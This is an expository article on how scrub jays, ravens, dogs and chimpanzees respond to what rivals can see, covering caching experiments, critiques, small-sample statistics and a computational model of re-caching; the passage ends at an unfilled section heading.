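# How jays, ravens and dogs respond to what others can see, and what this suggests about training AI to model other agents

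## How to test whether an animal knows what another can see

Visual perspective taking is the ability to act on what another individual can or cannot currently see. Since the late 1970s, comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have asked whether animals other than humans have this ability. Much of the evidence from outside the primates comes from dogs and from corvids, the family that includes jays and ravens.

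Corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, hide surplus food to eat later (biologists call this caching), and they steal one another's stores. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) summarises earlier work on how ravens guard against theft. They finish hiding food faster when other ravens are around, use obstacles to block others' view, wait for rivals to leave and keep away from food they have already hidden. Dogs face different social problems because they live with people. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues, 2024) reviews many studies in which dogs responded to whether a person's eyes were open, which way the person faced and whether a barrier stood in the way.

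The last common ancestor of corvids and dogs lived roughly 320 million years ago and probably lacked these skills. If so, the two lineages acquired them separately, through convergent evolution.

It is hard to tell from an animal's behaviour whether it knows what another can see. A raven that hides cheese behind a rock when a rival is near may understand that the rival cannot see through rock. Or it may have a learned or inherited habit of putting food behind rocks when rivals are near.

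### From following a gaze to attributing a false belief

Researchers distinguish several abilities, which can be roughly ranked from simplest to most complex. The simplest is gaze following, as when passers-by look up because someone on the pavement is staring at a roof. In the geometrical form, the follower walks round a wall to find out what the other person is staring at. Next is visual perspective taking, as when a child reaches for the biscuits only while her father's back is turned, because she is acting on what he can see now. Knowledge attribution also takes account of what others witnessed earlier. A woman looking for a parcel that came this morning, for example, asks the flatmate who was at home rather than the one who was out. The most complex is the attribution of false belief, as when a man moves the car keys from the hook to a drawer while his wife is away and expects her to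 go to the hook.

Researchers made false belief the standard test early on. In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind", meaning the ability to attribute mental states to itself and others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), three philosophers independently replied that researchers should test whether animals can attribute false beliefs. When two animals both know where the food is, each can use its own knowledge to predict where the other will go, without considering the other's mind. Predictions based on its own knowledge differ from predictions based on the other's beliefs only when the two animals believe different things.

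Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, gave chimpanzees and six-year-old children the same competitive game. The children took account of both a competitor's ignorance and false beliefs, but the chimpanzees seemed to take account only of ignorance. Later eye-tracking studies found that apes looked towards the place where a mistaken person would search, but several of the infant studies that the method is based on have since failed to replicate. The research on corvids and dogs is mostly about whether they understand what others see and know.

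### Chimpanzees competing for food

In early laboratory tests, chimpanzees mostly dealt with helpful humans, and they did poorly. They preferred to beg from a person facing them rather than one with her back turned, but they begged just as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see. Kaminski and colleagues note that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello were struck that these failures came from cooperative tasks with people, while the anecdotes from the wild that suggested chimpanzees know what others can see involved competition with other chimpanzees. Chimpanzees rarely tell one another where food is, so perhaps those in the tests had not understood what the humans were offering.

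In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, Hare, Call and colleagues (2000) had a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for food from rooms on opposite sides of a middle room. Through partly raised doors, both could watch a person lay out two pieces of food, and each could see the other looking. In the central comparison, both animals could see one piece, while the other lay on the subordinate's side of a small barrier, where only the subordinate could see it. Dominants took nearly everything they could see and reach. Subordinates went much more often for the piece that only they could see.

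A subordinate could do this by watching which way the dominant moved and taking what was left. To rule that out, the experimenters gave subordinates a small head start, and on some trials kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had chosen.

*Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) reports a second set of experiments, which tested knowing rather than seeing. The food always lay on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth screens, so the dominant could never see it at the moment of choice. The experiments varied what the dominant had seen beforehand. In the "uninformed" condition, its door stayed shut while a person hid the food. In the "misinformed" condition, it watched the hiding, but then the door closed and the person moved the food behind the other screen. In the matching controls, the dominant watched everything. Nine subordinates took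 part, and in both comparisons, every one whose score differed between conditions got more food when the dominant lacked accurate information.

The misinformed condition addresses the worry that a dominant might look threatening when it watches food being hidden, and that fear alone could hold the subordinate back. The dominant watched a hiding in this condition and in its control, so it had the same chance to intimidate in both. Subordinates also had no reason to learn that ignorant dominants don't approach, since dominants stayed away in only 11% of experimental trials and 7.6% of control trials.

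In another experiment, a dominant watched the food being hidden, and on some trials the experimenters then replaced that dominant with one that had not watched. Subordinates got more food against the newcomer, which suggests that they kept track of who had seen the hiding, as well as whether anyone had. In a third experiment, the subordinate chose between two hidden pieces of food, only one of which the dominant had seen hidden, and showed no reliable preference. Hare and colleagues attributed this to the changed nature of the competition. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and this experiment tested most directly whether subordinates knew which piece the dominant knew about.

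Another difficulty with the positive results, which Heyes (2015) points out in *Animal mindreading*, is that a dominant that knows where the food is will probably reach it faster and put the subordinate off. The amount of food a subordinate gets then reflects what the dominant knows, whatever the subordinate thinks the dominant knows. The decision whether to approach at all is a cleaner measure, but the evidence from it was weaker. Subordinates held back significantly more often in the control for the uninformed condition than in that condition itself, but the corresponding difference for the misinformed condition was not significant. Daniel Povinelli's laboratory in Louisiana also had trouble reproducing the competition results. Nanay (2020), in *Vicarious representation*, judges that later work replicated the basic finding about seeing with sufficient control.

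Despite their faults, these experiments became the model for the field. The animals needed no training, they already cared about the contest, and researchers could read the result from which food they chose. Whiten (2013), in *Humans are not alone in computing how others see the world*, credits the experiments with prompting related studies in other mammals and in birds. Corvids suit the method well because they already compete as owners and thieves of food. Scrub jays, for instance, re-cache food after a rival has watched them, so researchers can base a test on something the birds already do.

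### The logical problem, and a count of links

Povinelli was at first enthusiastic about the idea that chimpanzees have a theory of mind, but he became one of its strongest critics. With Derek Penn, he raised an objection now called the logical problem. An animal can't directly observe another's seeing, so it must rely on observable cues such as open eyes, a turned head or an unobstructed line from the eyes to the food. Those cues could drive its behaviour by themselves. On the mindreading account, the animal infers from the dominant facing the food that the dominant saw it, and therefore leaves the food alone. On the behaviour-reading account, the animal leaves the food alone because the dominant faced it, without inferring anything about what the dominant saw. Any experiment that changes what the dominant sees must do so by changing some cue, so both accounts predict the same choice.

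This applies to knowing as well as seeing. A subordinate might follow a rule that competitors who were visible when the food was hidden tend to win it. It could have learned that rule long before the experiment or been born with it.

Behaviour reading of this sort requires an animal to work out lines of sight around barriers and remember them for particular individuals. Some philosophers argue that this would be as demanding as theory of mind, and that humans also have only behaviour as evidence when they judge what others see.

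Andrew Whiten replies that researchers should look at many cues and many responses together. He calls the state that links them an intervening variable, a term psychologists already used for hidden states such as thirst. Going without water, eating dry food and receiving a salt injection each make a rat press a lever for water, drink more and put up with a bitter taste. It is simpler to suppose that all three causes produce one state, thirst, which in turn produces all three effects.

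Suppose a jay can use four cues that a rival knows where some food is: the rival hid it, the rival watched another bird hide it, the rival keeps glancing at the spot, or the rival was standing beside the spot when the food was uncovered. Suppose also that the jay has three useful responses, namely moving the food, staying away from it while the rival is near, and guarding it. If the jay links every cue separately to every response, it needs

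4 × 3 = 12 links.

If each cue instead leads to a single internal state, "the rival knows", and that state leads to each response, it needs

4 + 3 = 7 links.

The difference grows with each addition. A fifth cue requires three new links in the first jay but only one in the second. More importantly, that one link lets the new cue trigger all three responses in the second jay, including responses it has never made after that cue. An experimenter can test for these new responses.

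The same arithmetic shows why the two sides disagree about which explanation is simpler. With one cue and one response, the direct route takes one link and the intermediate state takes two. Sceptics looking at a single experiment can therefore say that the mental state is superfluous, and they appeal to this kind of parsimony in the exchange Andrews describes in *Snipping or Editing?*. Defenders look across the whole set of experiments, where one state can replace many rules. By one published count, Penn and Povinelli needed at least nine separate rules to cover the chimpanzee results of the time.

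Heyes doubts that success with a new cue is enough to show that an animal knows what another can see. The animal may respond to the new cue because it physically resembles an old one, or because it has met the two together. For example, a bird that hides food at a spot often glances at the spot too. Experiments with rats show that after such pairings, a response to one stimulus can transfer to the other without direct training. The count also doesn't establish what the internal state represents, which might be "the rival knows" or just "this food is at risk".

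### Borrowing the animal's own experience

Cecilia Heyes proposed a way round the problem in 1998, using two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that differ from the outside only in the colour of their frames. The animal first wears each pair in turn and learns which one it can see through. It then meets another individual wearing one of the pairs, and the experimenter records whether the animal behaves as though that individual can see.

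The design is strong because the animal has never watched anyone behave differently in red frames and in blue ones, so it cannot have learned a rule connecting the colour to what others do. It can learn what the colour means only from its own experience of seeing or not seeing, which it must then apply to somebody else. Researchers call this experience projection.

This design is hard to get right. The colours must be the only visible difference during the test, and the animal must not have come to dislike the opaque colour itself, or it may respond to that dislike. Heyes suggests an additional check in which two groups of ravens learn opposite rules. One group learns that rivals behind the transparent screen are more likely to take the food, and the other learns that rivals behind the opaque screen are. If ravens attribute seeing, the first group should learn faster, because its rule fits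 what the rivals can see.

Infants of 18 months passed a version of the test with trick blindfolds, which looked opaque but were see-through to the wearer. Infants who had worn a trick blindfold followed a blindfolded adult's gaze more than those who had worn an ordinary one. Chimpanzees' experience had no effect when they followed gaze but a clear effect when they stole food. Researchers have since tried related designs on ravens, using peepholes, and on dogs, using screens inside tunnels.

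The philosopher Robert Lurz objects that even a perfect score would not show that an animal knows what another can see. The animal might learn that blue things are opaque, simply as a fact about those things, and combine this with a rule about rivals whose line to the food is blocked. Heyes grants that this is possible but sees no independent evidence that any animal thinks of opacity in that way. Even on Lurz's account, the animal would be applying a property it had discovered for itself to a rival's situation for the first time. Lonardo and colleagues consider experience projection the best available way to distinguish the two accounts.

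### What seven or nine birds can show

Hand-raised corvids are scarce, and many experiments use only seven to nine birds. Researchers usually test whether the birds behave differently in two conditions and report a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the conditions had no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

Suppose that four out of five of all jays guard their food better when watched, and an experimenter tests seven and counts how many do so. A two-sided test reaches significance only if all seven go the same way, and the chance that all seven show the true effect is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. With nine birds, eight are enough and the chance rises to about 44%, so the experimenter would still miss a real and widespread tendency more often than not. In the misinformed comparison of the chimpanzee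 experiments, only four subordinates differed in how often they stayed in their own cage. All four differed in the predicted direction, but the result was not significant because the smallest p-value possible in a one-sided test with four animals is 1/16, or 0.0625.

A finding of "no significant difference" is poor evidence that two conditions are the same. Bugnyar and colleagues wanted to show that nine ravens near an open peephole behaved differently from unobserved ravens and similarly to observed ones. For the time taken to finish hiding food, the first comparison gave a p-value of 0.012, with every bird quicker near the peephole. The second gave 0.08, which they interpreted as no difference. But 0.08 includes a correction for making several comparisons, and without it the p-value is about 0.03. The evidence that the ravens behaved differently from unobserved birds is therefore much stronger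 than the evidence that they behaved like observed ones.

Small samples also distort positive results. When only a large difference can reach significance, the experiments that reach it tend to overstate the true effect, and repeat experiments often find a smaller one. Running more trials with the same birds gives a better estimate of how those birds behave, but it doesn't show how well they represent their species, especially if they grew up together in one aviary. Pet dogs are much easier to recruit, and Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 of them.

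## Scrub jays that hide food again after being watched

The western scrub-jay hides nuts, seeds and insects, and steals other jays' stores when it has seen where they are. Nicola Clayton became interested in this while working at the University of California, Davis, where jays carried off scraps of people's lunches and buried them around the campus. *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, 2006) reports that after burying food with other jays nearby, a jay often flew to a perch, waited for them to leave, and then came back and moved the food somewhere else, which biologists call re-caching.

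This looks like a precaution against thieves that saw where the food was hidden. But a wild jay has many reasons to return to its food, and a person watching on a campus lawn can't control what the other jays see. Clayton and Nathan Emery therefore tested the behaviour in the laboratory. They published the experiment in 2001, and their group's later work built on it.

### Alone with the food three hours later

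The two jays sat in separate cages 20 cm apart and could see each other through a clear panel in the back of each cage. After a night without food, the storing jay received a bowl of 50 wax worms, which are moth larvae. Emery told the reporter Susan Milius in 2001 that to a scrub jay these are "like Belgian truffles". The jay also received an ice-cube tray full of sand to hide the worms in. Each tray had its own arrangement of Lego bricks so that the jay could tell the trays apart.

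The jay had 15 minutes to hide worms in a tray. On some trials the neighbour could see clearly, and on others a towel over the back of the cage blocked its view. The experimenters then took the tray away. Three hours later they returned it for 10 minutes, along with a tray the jay had never used. The jay could eat the worms it dug up or hide them again, in old places or new ones. The neighbour never saw this part.

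At Davis, the seven jays in the main group re-cached an average of 2.19 worms per trial when the neighbour had watched them hide the food in the morning, and 0.57 when they had hidden it in private. Emery and Clayton repeated the experiment after the birds moved from an outdoor aviary there to an indoor quarantine room in Cambridge, and the averages were 2.74 and 0.36. The published test statistics imply that in each place at least six of the seven birds re-cached more after a neighbour had watched. Those birds mostly chose new sites, which the neighbour could not have known about.

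At Davis, the jays re-hid 44% of the worms they dug up if the neighbour had watched them hide the worms, against 6% if it hadn't. They had also hidden more worms when watched (8.19 against 4.71), but having more to move doesn't explain why they re-hid a larger share. At Cambridge, where they had hidden similar numbers in both conditions, the shares were 28% and 8%. The Cambridge run used the same seven birds, so it adds little evidence about scrub jays in general.

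This design is useful because the jay was alone in both conditions when it decided whether to move the food. Unlike a subordinate chimpanzee facing a dominant one, it had no rival to react to, so the difference between conditions must have come from something the jay retained from the morning.

It is less clear what the jay remembered. The towel kept each bird from seeing the other, so the storing jay would behave the same way whether it remembered that another bird had been in view or that another bird had watched it hide the food.

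### Which tray, and which bird

Another, simpler explanation was that hiding food in front of another jay might leave a bird generally unsettled, so that it re-hides whatever it finds for the rest of the day. Such a bird would not need to remember any particular hiding place.

To test this, Emery and Clayton gave the same jays two trays, one straight after the other. The neighbour watched the jay fill one tray, and the towel blocked its view of the other. The order varied. Three hours later the jay received both trays at once, along with a new one. If being watched recently gave the jay a general urge to re-cache, it should have treated the two trays alike, since it had filled both in the same session and was in the same state of mind when it got them back.

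The jays re-cached an average of 2.00 worms from the tray that the neighbour had seen them fill, and 0.14 from the private tray. The second figure also has a standard error of 0.14, as it would if one bird had done all the re-caching, so six of the seven jays apparently moved nothing from the private tray. The jays also dug up more worms from the watched tray (3.00 against 1.21), but they still re-hid a larger share of them (45% against 4%).

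A general urge to re-cache can't explain this result. The jays must have connected the neighbour with a particular tray. They could have remembered what the neighbour saw, or they could have come to associate the tray with an unpleasant 15 minutes.

Jays also have reason to remember which bird was watching. According to Clayton in Science News' *Jay Watch* (2006), high-ranking jays steal from those below them, while low-ranking jays steal from one another but not from their superiors. Mates let each other take food freely.

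Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006), in *Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When*, tested whether jays treat their stored food differently depending on who watched them hide it. Each jay hid worms in front of a dominant bird, a subordinate bird or its own partner, or in private. The jays put more of the food far from the onlooker when a dominant or subordinate bird was watching than they did when alone, but not when their partner was watching. When they later recovered their food in private, they moved the most food after a dominant bird had watched.

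The main experiment used two onlookers and two trays. The philosophy paper *Thinking of Oneself as Someone*, which uses the experiment as an example, describes the procedure. While bird A watched, the jay could hide food only in tray A, although tray B was in sight. Then bird B took A's place, and the jay could hide food only in tray B. When the jay returned for its food, it had both trays, and one of the onlookers was back. With A present, the jay moved food out of tray A, often shifting it back and forth several times, and left tray B alone.

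Clayton described the wider pattern to the podcast Science Update. A jay that comes back and finds no other bird there moves its food once. If the original onlooker is there, the jay moves the food several times, perhaps to confuse the onlooker. If the only other bird there did not see the food being hidden, the jay leaves it where it is.

The jays' response to the new bird rules out the explanation that they move food whenever a rival is present. It is also sensible to leave the food alone in front of a bird that knows nothing, because moving it would reveal where it is. The result is similar to that of the chimpanzee experiment in which an uninformed newcomer replaced the dominant chimpanzee. The jays' task was harder because each onlooker had seen something, and the jays had to remember which bird had watched which tray.

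Bird A might have stared at tray A because it had watched worms go in there, and the storing jay might simply have protected whichever tray the other bird stared at. Dally and colleagues looked for signs that the onlooker's behaviour was prompting the jays and found none, but with so few birds, that is only moderately reassuring.

*Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, a 2012 paper that simulates the jays on a computer, suggests instead that seeing bird A again might bring back the stress the jay felt while hiding food in front of A, and that this might make it move the food associated with that memory. The jay would need to remember that A and tray A went together, but it would not need to think about what A knows. Both onlookers in the experiment had a full view of "their" tray, so the result can't show whether the jay responded to what an onlooker had seen or only to its presence.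 Clayton did not claim that the experiment showed theory of mind, and the psychologist Thomas Suddendorf, who called the birds' abilities impressive, agreed with her caution.

### Hiding food where a rival sees or hears less

The jays also take precautions while hiding food. In a 2004 experiment, Joanna Dally, Emery and Clayton offered them a shaded tray and a well-lit one. In private, the jays used both about equally. When another jay was watching, they put roughly 80% of their worms in the shade, which would make it harder for the onlooker to see exactly where each one went.

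*Cache protection strategies by western scrub-jays, Aphelocoma californica* (Dally, Emery and Clayton, 2005) reports three experiments that varied how far hiding places were from an onlooking bird and whether it could see them. The first offered a near tray and a far one. Watched jays preferred the far tray, while jays behind a screen used the two equally. In the second, the jays could also put food out of the onlooker's sight, and they mostly chose places that were both distant and hidden. When they hid a worm in full view, they moved it repeatedly. In the third, both trays were equally far from the onlooker, but only one was out of its view. The jays preferred the hidden tray when another bird was watching and had no preference otherwise.

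A nervous jay might hide its food far from a rival just because it keeps away from the rival itself. The third experiment is important because this can't explain a preference between two trays at the same distance from the rival.

A barrier, however, blocks the view in both directions. A jay that hides food behind one can't see the rival while it works, and it may just prefer to work where no rival is in sight. *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* proposes roughly this kind of rule, in which jays have learned to hide food where onlookers are hard to see. The shade experiment is harder to explain this way, because a jay in shade can still see its rival clearly, while the rival's view of the jay gets worse. A sceptic could propose that jays have a separate habit of using dark places when they are in company, but Whiten's count of links favours a single internal state over one habit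 for shade and another for barriers.

In all these experiments the jays still put some food in the risky places. About 20% of the worms went into the well-lit tray, and about 25% into the near tray or the tray in full view. Dally and colleagues suggest that this may be deliberate, because a jay whose choices are unpredictable is harder to rob. Alternatively, the jays' preference for safer places may just be imperfect.

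The risky worms make a useful test because the jay later meets safe and unsafe food from the same session. Jays that had been watched while hiding worms in the morning recovered them in private in the afternoon. They mainly moved the worms in the well-lit, near or visible tray to new places, which they seldom did if they had hidden them in private. They mostly left alone the worms they had managed to conceal, so their precautions at recovery matched those at hiding.

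Experiments with sound can also test whether jays respond to what a rival can perceive or only to the sight of the rival. In *Western scrub-jays conceal auditory information when competitors can hear but cannot see*, Stulp, Emery and colleagues (2009) gave jays one tray of small pebbles, which rattled when a bird pushed food into them, and one tray of soil, which made hardly any noise. When a rival could hear the jay but not see it, the jay put a smaller share of its food in the pebbles than when it was alone or when the rival could both see and hear it.

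The jays avoided the pebbles most when they were out of the rival's sight. A jay in full view gains little from being quiet, since the rival can watch where the food goes. If jays became quieter whenever they were worried about a rival, they should have avoided the pebbles at least as much when the rival was visible. A preference for working out of a rival's sight doesn't explain the result either, because the jays were already out of sight when they were quietest. Jays might still be more nervous of a rival they can hear or remember but can't see, and nervous birds might keep quiet. But the jays' choice of tray does match the information the rival could have used to find the food.

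The University of Cambridge reported in 2012 that Eurasian jays, a related species, also make less noise when storing food near a potential thief. They call less, too, while spying on another bird that is hiding food. Eurasian jays may not share scrub jays' other precautions to the same extent. *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (2021) tested them with barriers and found little sign of such protection.

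### What a thief learns

The best-known claim from the 2001 experiment is about the jays' past experience. Emery and Clayton tested 21 hand-raised adults in three groups of seven. All had hidden and recovered food many times, but they had played different parts in an earlier study of learning by observation. One group had watched other jays hide food and then stolen it. Another had watched but never had the chance to steal. The third had heard but not seen another jay hiding food, then searched for it and stolen it.

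All three groups took the re-caching test at Cambridge:

| Earlier experience | Worms re-cached after a neighbour watched | Worms re-cached after hiding in private | Share of recovered worms re-cached (watched / private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched and stole | 2.74 | 0.36 | 28% / 8% |
| Watched only | 0.69 | 0.29 | 10% / 6% |
| Stole only | 2.09 | 0.62 | 44% / 9% |

The two groups with a history of theft re-cached significantly more after a neighbour had watched, and the group without one did not. "It takes a thief to know a thief," Emery told Milius. On this interpretation, a jay that has stolen food uses that experience to predict what an onlooker will do. This would be experience projection, the ability that the goggles test is meant to detect. Clayton and colleagues noted in 2006 that nobody had yet shown it in any great ape other than humans. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a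 2025 review, repeats the claim about jays without reservation.

The statistical evidence that the groups differ is weaker than this suggests. Emery and Clayton tested each group separately, comparing watched trials with private ones, and never compared the groups with each other. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ, because two groups with quite similar averages can have p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

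The published averages and standard errors allow a rough version of the missing comparison. After a neighbour had watched, the jays that had only stolen re-cached an average of 1.40 more worms than the jays that had only watched, with a standard error of about 0.66. With seven birds in each group, that difference falls just short of significance. The share of worms re-cached differed by 34 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, which is comfortably significant. So the groups probably did differ, but the strength of the evidence depends on the measure.

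The result for the jays that had only watched is also hard to interpret. The test gives their statistic, 1.60, when only three of the seven birds behave differently in the two conditions and all three re-cache more after a neighbour has watched. The other four presumably re-cached nothing either time. Three birds are too few for this test to reach significance, as were the four chimpanzees in the misinformed comparison. We can fairly conclude that these jays re-cached very little, but not that being watched made no difference to them.

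Emery and Clayton do not report assigning the birds to groups at random. They describe the groups by what the birds had done in the previous study. If the groups differed in some other way, such as boldness or rank, that could affect re-caching too. One known difference is that the jays that had only watched also served as the neighbours in the re-caching experiments, so they had repeatedly sat in the next cage watching another jay hide worms that they themselves never got to eat.

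If theft does make jays re-cache, Clayton and colleagues argue that two simple explanations for it fail. Re-caching can't be innate, they say, because jays without experience of theft would do it too. And the jays can't have learned it through reward, because they had at most three trials in each condition and never got to recover the worms they had re-hidden.

The argument against innateness is incomplete, because animals inherit many tendencies that appear only after a particular experience, and stealing might trigger this one. The argument about reward holds for the experiment itself, but these were adult birds that had been hiding food for years. They also learn quickly from what happens to their hidden food. In a later experiment, the researchers secretly replaced the jays' hidden worms with foul-tasting ones, and after two trials the jays were hiding fewer worms than peanuts. A jay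 might have learned long before 2001 that moving food helps protect it. But the birds that had never stolen had just as much experience of hiding and recovering food, so the explanation for the difference between the groups has to involve theft.

*After 150 years of watching* (2022) compares Clayton's interpretation with the behaviour-reading account of Penn and Povinelli, who hold that the jays learned to re-cache when watched. It points out that both interpretations start from the same experiences. The two sides disagree about what the jays learned from those experiences.

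*Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'* suggests that stealing teaches a jay that trays can move between cages. Normally a jay in the next cage is harmless because it can't reach the food, and a jay that has never stolen has no reason to think otherwise. But a jay that has stolen has found another bird's tray, full of food, in its own cage. After that, it treats a neighbour looking at its tray as a threat, and it need not have imagined itself in the neighbour's position to do so. The paper combines this explanation with its theory that stress drives re-caching. *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* disputes that theory, but a jay could learn that neighbours are dangerous whether or not stress is what makes it act.

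This suggestion accounts well for the jays that had stolen without watching, the group that experience projection has most trouble explaining. These jays had heard another jay hiding food and then searched for it, so their thefts could not have taught them that seeing food hidden helps a thief to find it. If they were projecting their own experience onto the neighbour, they should have worried about any neighbour within earshot, including the one behind the towel, which was in the same position they had been in. Yet they re-cached 2.09 worms after hiding food near a visible neighbour and only 0.62 after hiding it near a screened one. They must have learned the connection between watching and theft some other way, perhaps from life in the aviary before the experiments began. The threat account explains the difference because a neighbour in plain view is a more alarming reminder than a towel.

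Emery and Clayton (2016), in *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, mention these birds and call the question of why the birds protected their food most intriguing, but don't answer it. They defend the general idea more fully. People can predict others by reasoning from outward signs, such as where someone is looking, or by recalling how they themselves felt in the same situation. Emery and Clayton call the second method simulation and think researchers have neglected it in animals.

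In their example, a toy snake springs out of a box when someone opens it. A person whom the snake has frightened stops a friend from opening the box but lets an enemy open it. A bad memory of the box could by itself explain stopping the friend, but it would lead the person to stop the enemy too.

The jays' behaviour towards their partners comes closest to this, though not very close. They hid food in front of a partner much as they did when alone, but took precautions in front of rivals. A jay has learned from living with its partner how the partner treats its food, so it could ignore the partner and guard against rivals without recalling what it was like to steal.

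Stealing food also teaches a jay more than a goggles test would, since that test teaches an animal only whether it can see through a barrier. A jay that steals learns that food in a strange tray is edible, that trays get moved and that one bird can eat food another has hidden. Any of these lessons might make it more careful with its own food.

An experiment could test whether jays must have stolen food themselves before they start re-caching, or whether it is enough to learn that neighbours can reach their food. Experimenters would randomly assign young jays that had never stolen to different groups. Jays in one group would steal from a neighbour's tray. Jays in another would never steal, but each would see the experimenters carry its own tray into the neighbour's cage and bring it back. If learning that neighbours can reach their food is enough, both groups should start re-caching. If jays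 need to have stolen, only the first group should.

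## A simulated jay and the attempts to repeat the jay experiments

All the explanations of re-caching so far suppose that the jay remembers something about its neighbour, even if only that its company was unpleasant. *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* describes a computer program that produces much of the same behaviour without any such memory. Elske van der Vaart, Rineke Verbrugge and Charlotte Hemelrijk wrote the paper in response to a common complaint that behaviour-reading accounts need a new rule for almost every experiment. To explain several results with a single cause, they proposed that stress makes jays hide food, and that hiding the same food repeatedly muddles their memory of where it is.

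Some evidence supports the link between stress and hiding food. Various birds store more when they are underweight or their habitat is poor, and scrub jays often hide more when another jay is watching. But Clark's nutcrackers, which are also corvids, hide less when watched. In the 2001 experiments, scrub jays at Davis hid more in front of a neighbour than when alone, while those in Cambridge hid about the same amount either way.

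### How the virtual bird decides

The "virtual bird" has three kinds of memory: that it hid food at a site, that it searched a site and found food, and that it searched a site and found nothing. Each memory has a strength, which grows with use and fades with time. The formula is adapted from ACT-R, a computer model of human memory. Van der Vaart, Hemelrijk and Verbrugge, in *Learning Where (Not) To Cache*, give it for an earlier version of the program. Leaving out a fixed weight, it is

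strength = t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + …

Each t is the number of steps since the bird had a particular experience, and d is the rate of decay. Hiding or searching once counts as one step. In the 2012 program d is 0.2, so an experience adds 1 to the strength after one step, 0.63 after ten and 0.40 after a hundred. The hours between sessions don't count, because real scrub jays start to forget where their food is only after several days.

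To choose a site, the program scores every hole in the trays and picks the one with the highest score. When the bird is hiding food, a hole scores lower if the bird remembers using it already or if it is close to an onlooker. The preference for holes far from onlookers is the only rule the modellers assume the bird learned beforehand. When the bird is looking for food, a hole scores higher if the bird remembers hiding food there and lower if it remembers searching there.

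The program also adds a random amount to every score, which makes recall unreliable:

noise = n × ln((1 − r) / r)

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1, and n is set to 0.3. About half of these amounts fall between −0.33 and +0.33, so they can easily reverse the order of two holes with similar scores.

Stress affects the simulated bird at two points. The first is while an onlooker is present, when the bird sometimes digs up a worm it has just buried and buries it somewhere else. The chance of this is 0.6 in front of an ordinary neighbour, 0.8 in front of a dominant bird and 0.4 in front of a subordinate one. At 0.6, the simulated birds moved their worms an average of 1.29 times while watched, close to the 1.2 recorded for real jays.

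Later, when the bird is alone and looking for its food, stress comes from failed searches. Each time it finds a worm, the program calculates a risk for the tray:

risk = F / (F + S)

F is the total strength of the bird's memories of failed searches in that tray, and S is the same total for successful searches. Both totals include only searches at or next to holes where the bird hid food. The bird hides the worm again if the risk is above 0.6, which the modellers call the stress threshold.

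### One worm and three holes

Suppose a virtual bird buries a worm while a neighbour watches, then moves it to a second hole and then to a third. The program records that the bird hid food in each hole, and it doesn't erase the first two records when the bird moves the worm. When the bird starts searching a few hours later, it remembers hiding food in all three holes, but only the third contains the worm.

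The bird's memory of the third hole is only slightly fresher than the others. Memories of holes used ten and fourteen steps ago have strengths of about 0.63 and 0.59, and the noise is large enough to hide that difference, so the bird may well search the two empty holes first. If it does, and its memories of the three searches are about equally strong, the risk when it finds the worm is 2/3, or 0.67. This is above the threshold, so it re-caches the worm.

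A bird that hid its worm in private would remember one hole. If it found the worm there on its first attempt, the risk would be zero and it would keep the worm. The two birds behave differently because their searches went differently, and neither remembers whether a neighbour was present.

### What the program reproduces

The modellers simulated two published experiments 100 times each, using as many virtual birds as there had been real ones. In the first, seven virtual birds re-cached a larger share of their worms after being watched (p = 0.03). They also re-cached a larger share from the watched tray when they got it back together with a private one (p = 0.02). In real jays, that result had ruled out a general urge to re-cache. The program reproduces it because it calculates the risk separately for each tray, and only the watched tray has many holes that the bird wrongly remembers as full.

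The second simulation copied the experiment in which nine jays hid food in front of a dominant bird, a subordinate bird or nobody. Like the real jays, the virtual birds re-cached most after a dominant bird had watched. But the modellers had already set the virtual birds to move food more often in front of dominant onlookers, so the program only had to carry that difference over from one session to the next.

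Real jays that had been watched seemed to re-cache a larger share of the worms they had hidden near the onlooker, although there were too few birds for a statistical test. The virtual birds did too, although their program has no rule for protecting those worms. The program steers the birds away from onlookers, so only about a quarter of their worms end up in the near tray. A misplaced search there is more likely to hit an empty hole, so failures build up and re-caching becomes more likely. Birds can therefore appear to protect their most exposed food just because that tray contains less food.

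Van der Vaart and colleagues tuned the decay, the noise and the stress threshold to match real birds, and a model with adjustable settings can often be made to fit. However, they report that the results depended only mildly on the exact values. They had checked the earlier version in the same way, using experiments in which people stole or moved jays' hidden food. Of the 729 combinations of settings they tried, 565 gave the right preferences among trays. With the others, the virtual birds learned nothing or learned very slowly.

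The virtual bird always recovers all its worms, whereas real jays recovered between 39% and 73% of theirs. Real jays also sometimes recovered a larger share of the food they had hidden while being watched, a preference the program can't explain.

The simulated jay also needs additions to cover other experiments. To make it use shade and barriers, the modellers would broaden its one learned rule from preferring places far from onlookers to preferring places where onlookers are hard to see. They would also add their suggestion that only jays that have stolen before find a neighbour in the next cage stressful.

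The experiment with two onlookers is harder to explain with the model. The modellers suggest that a returning onlooker revives the jay's earlier stress. This requires the jay to remember which bird was there, and the virtual bird doesn't store that information.

The modellers made four testable predictions. Jays that re-cache a lot during recovery should also have moved their food a lot while first hiding it. In the recovery session, jays should start re-caching only after several failed searches. They should always re-cache a larger share from emptier trays, even if an experimenter has decided how much food goes in each tray. Finally, any source of stress should increase re-caching, even if no other bird is involved. An experimenter could test this by secretly removing some of a jay's food.

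### Eight jays and the stolen peanuts

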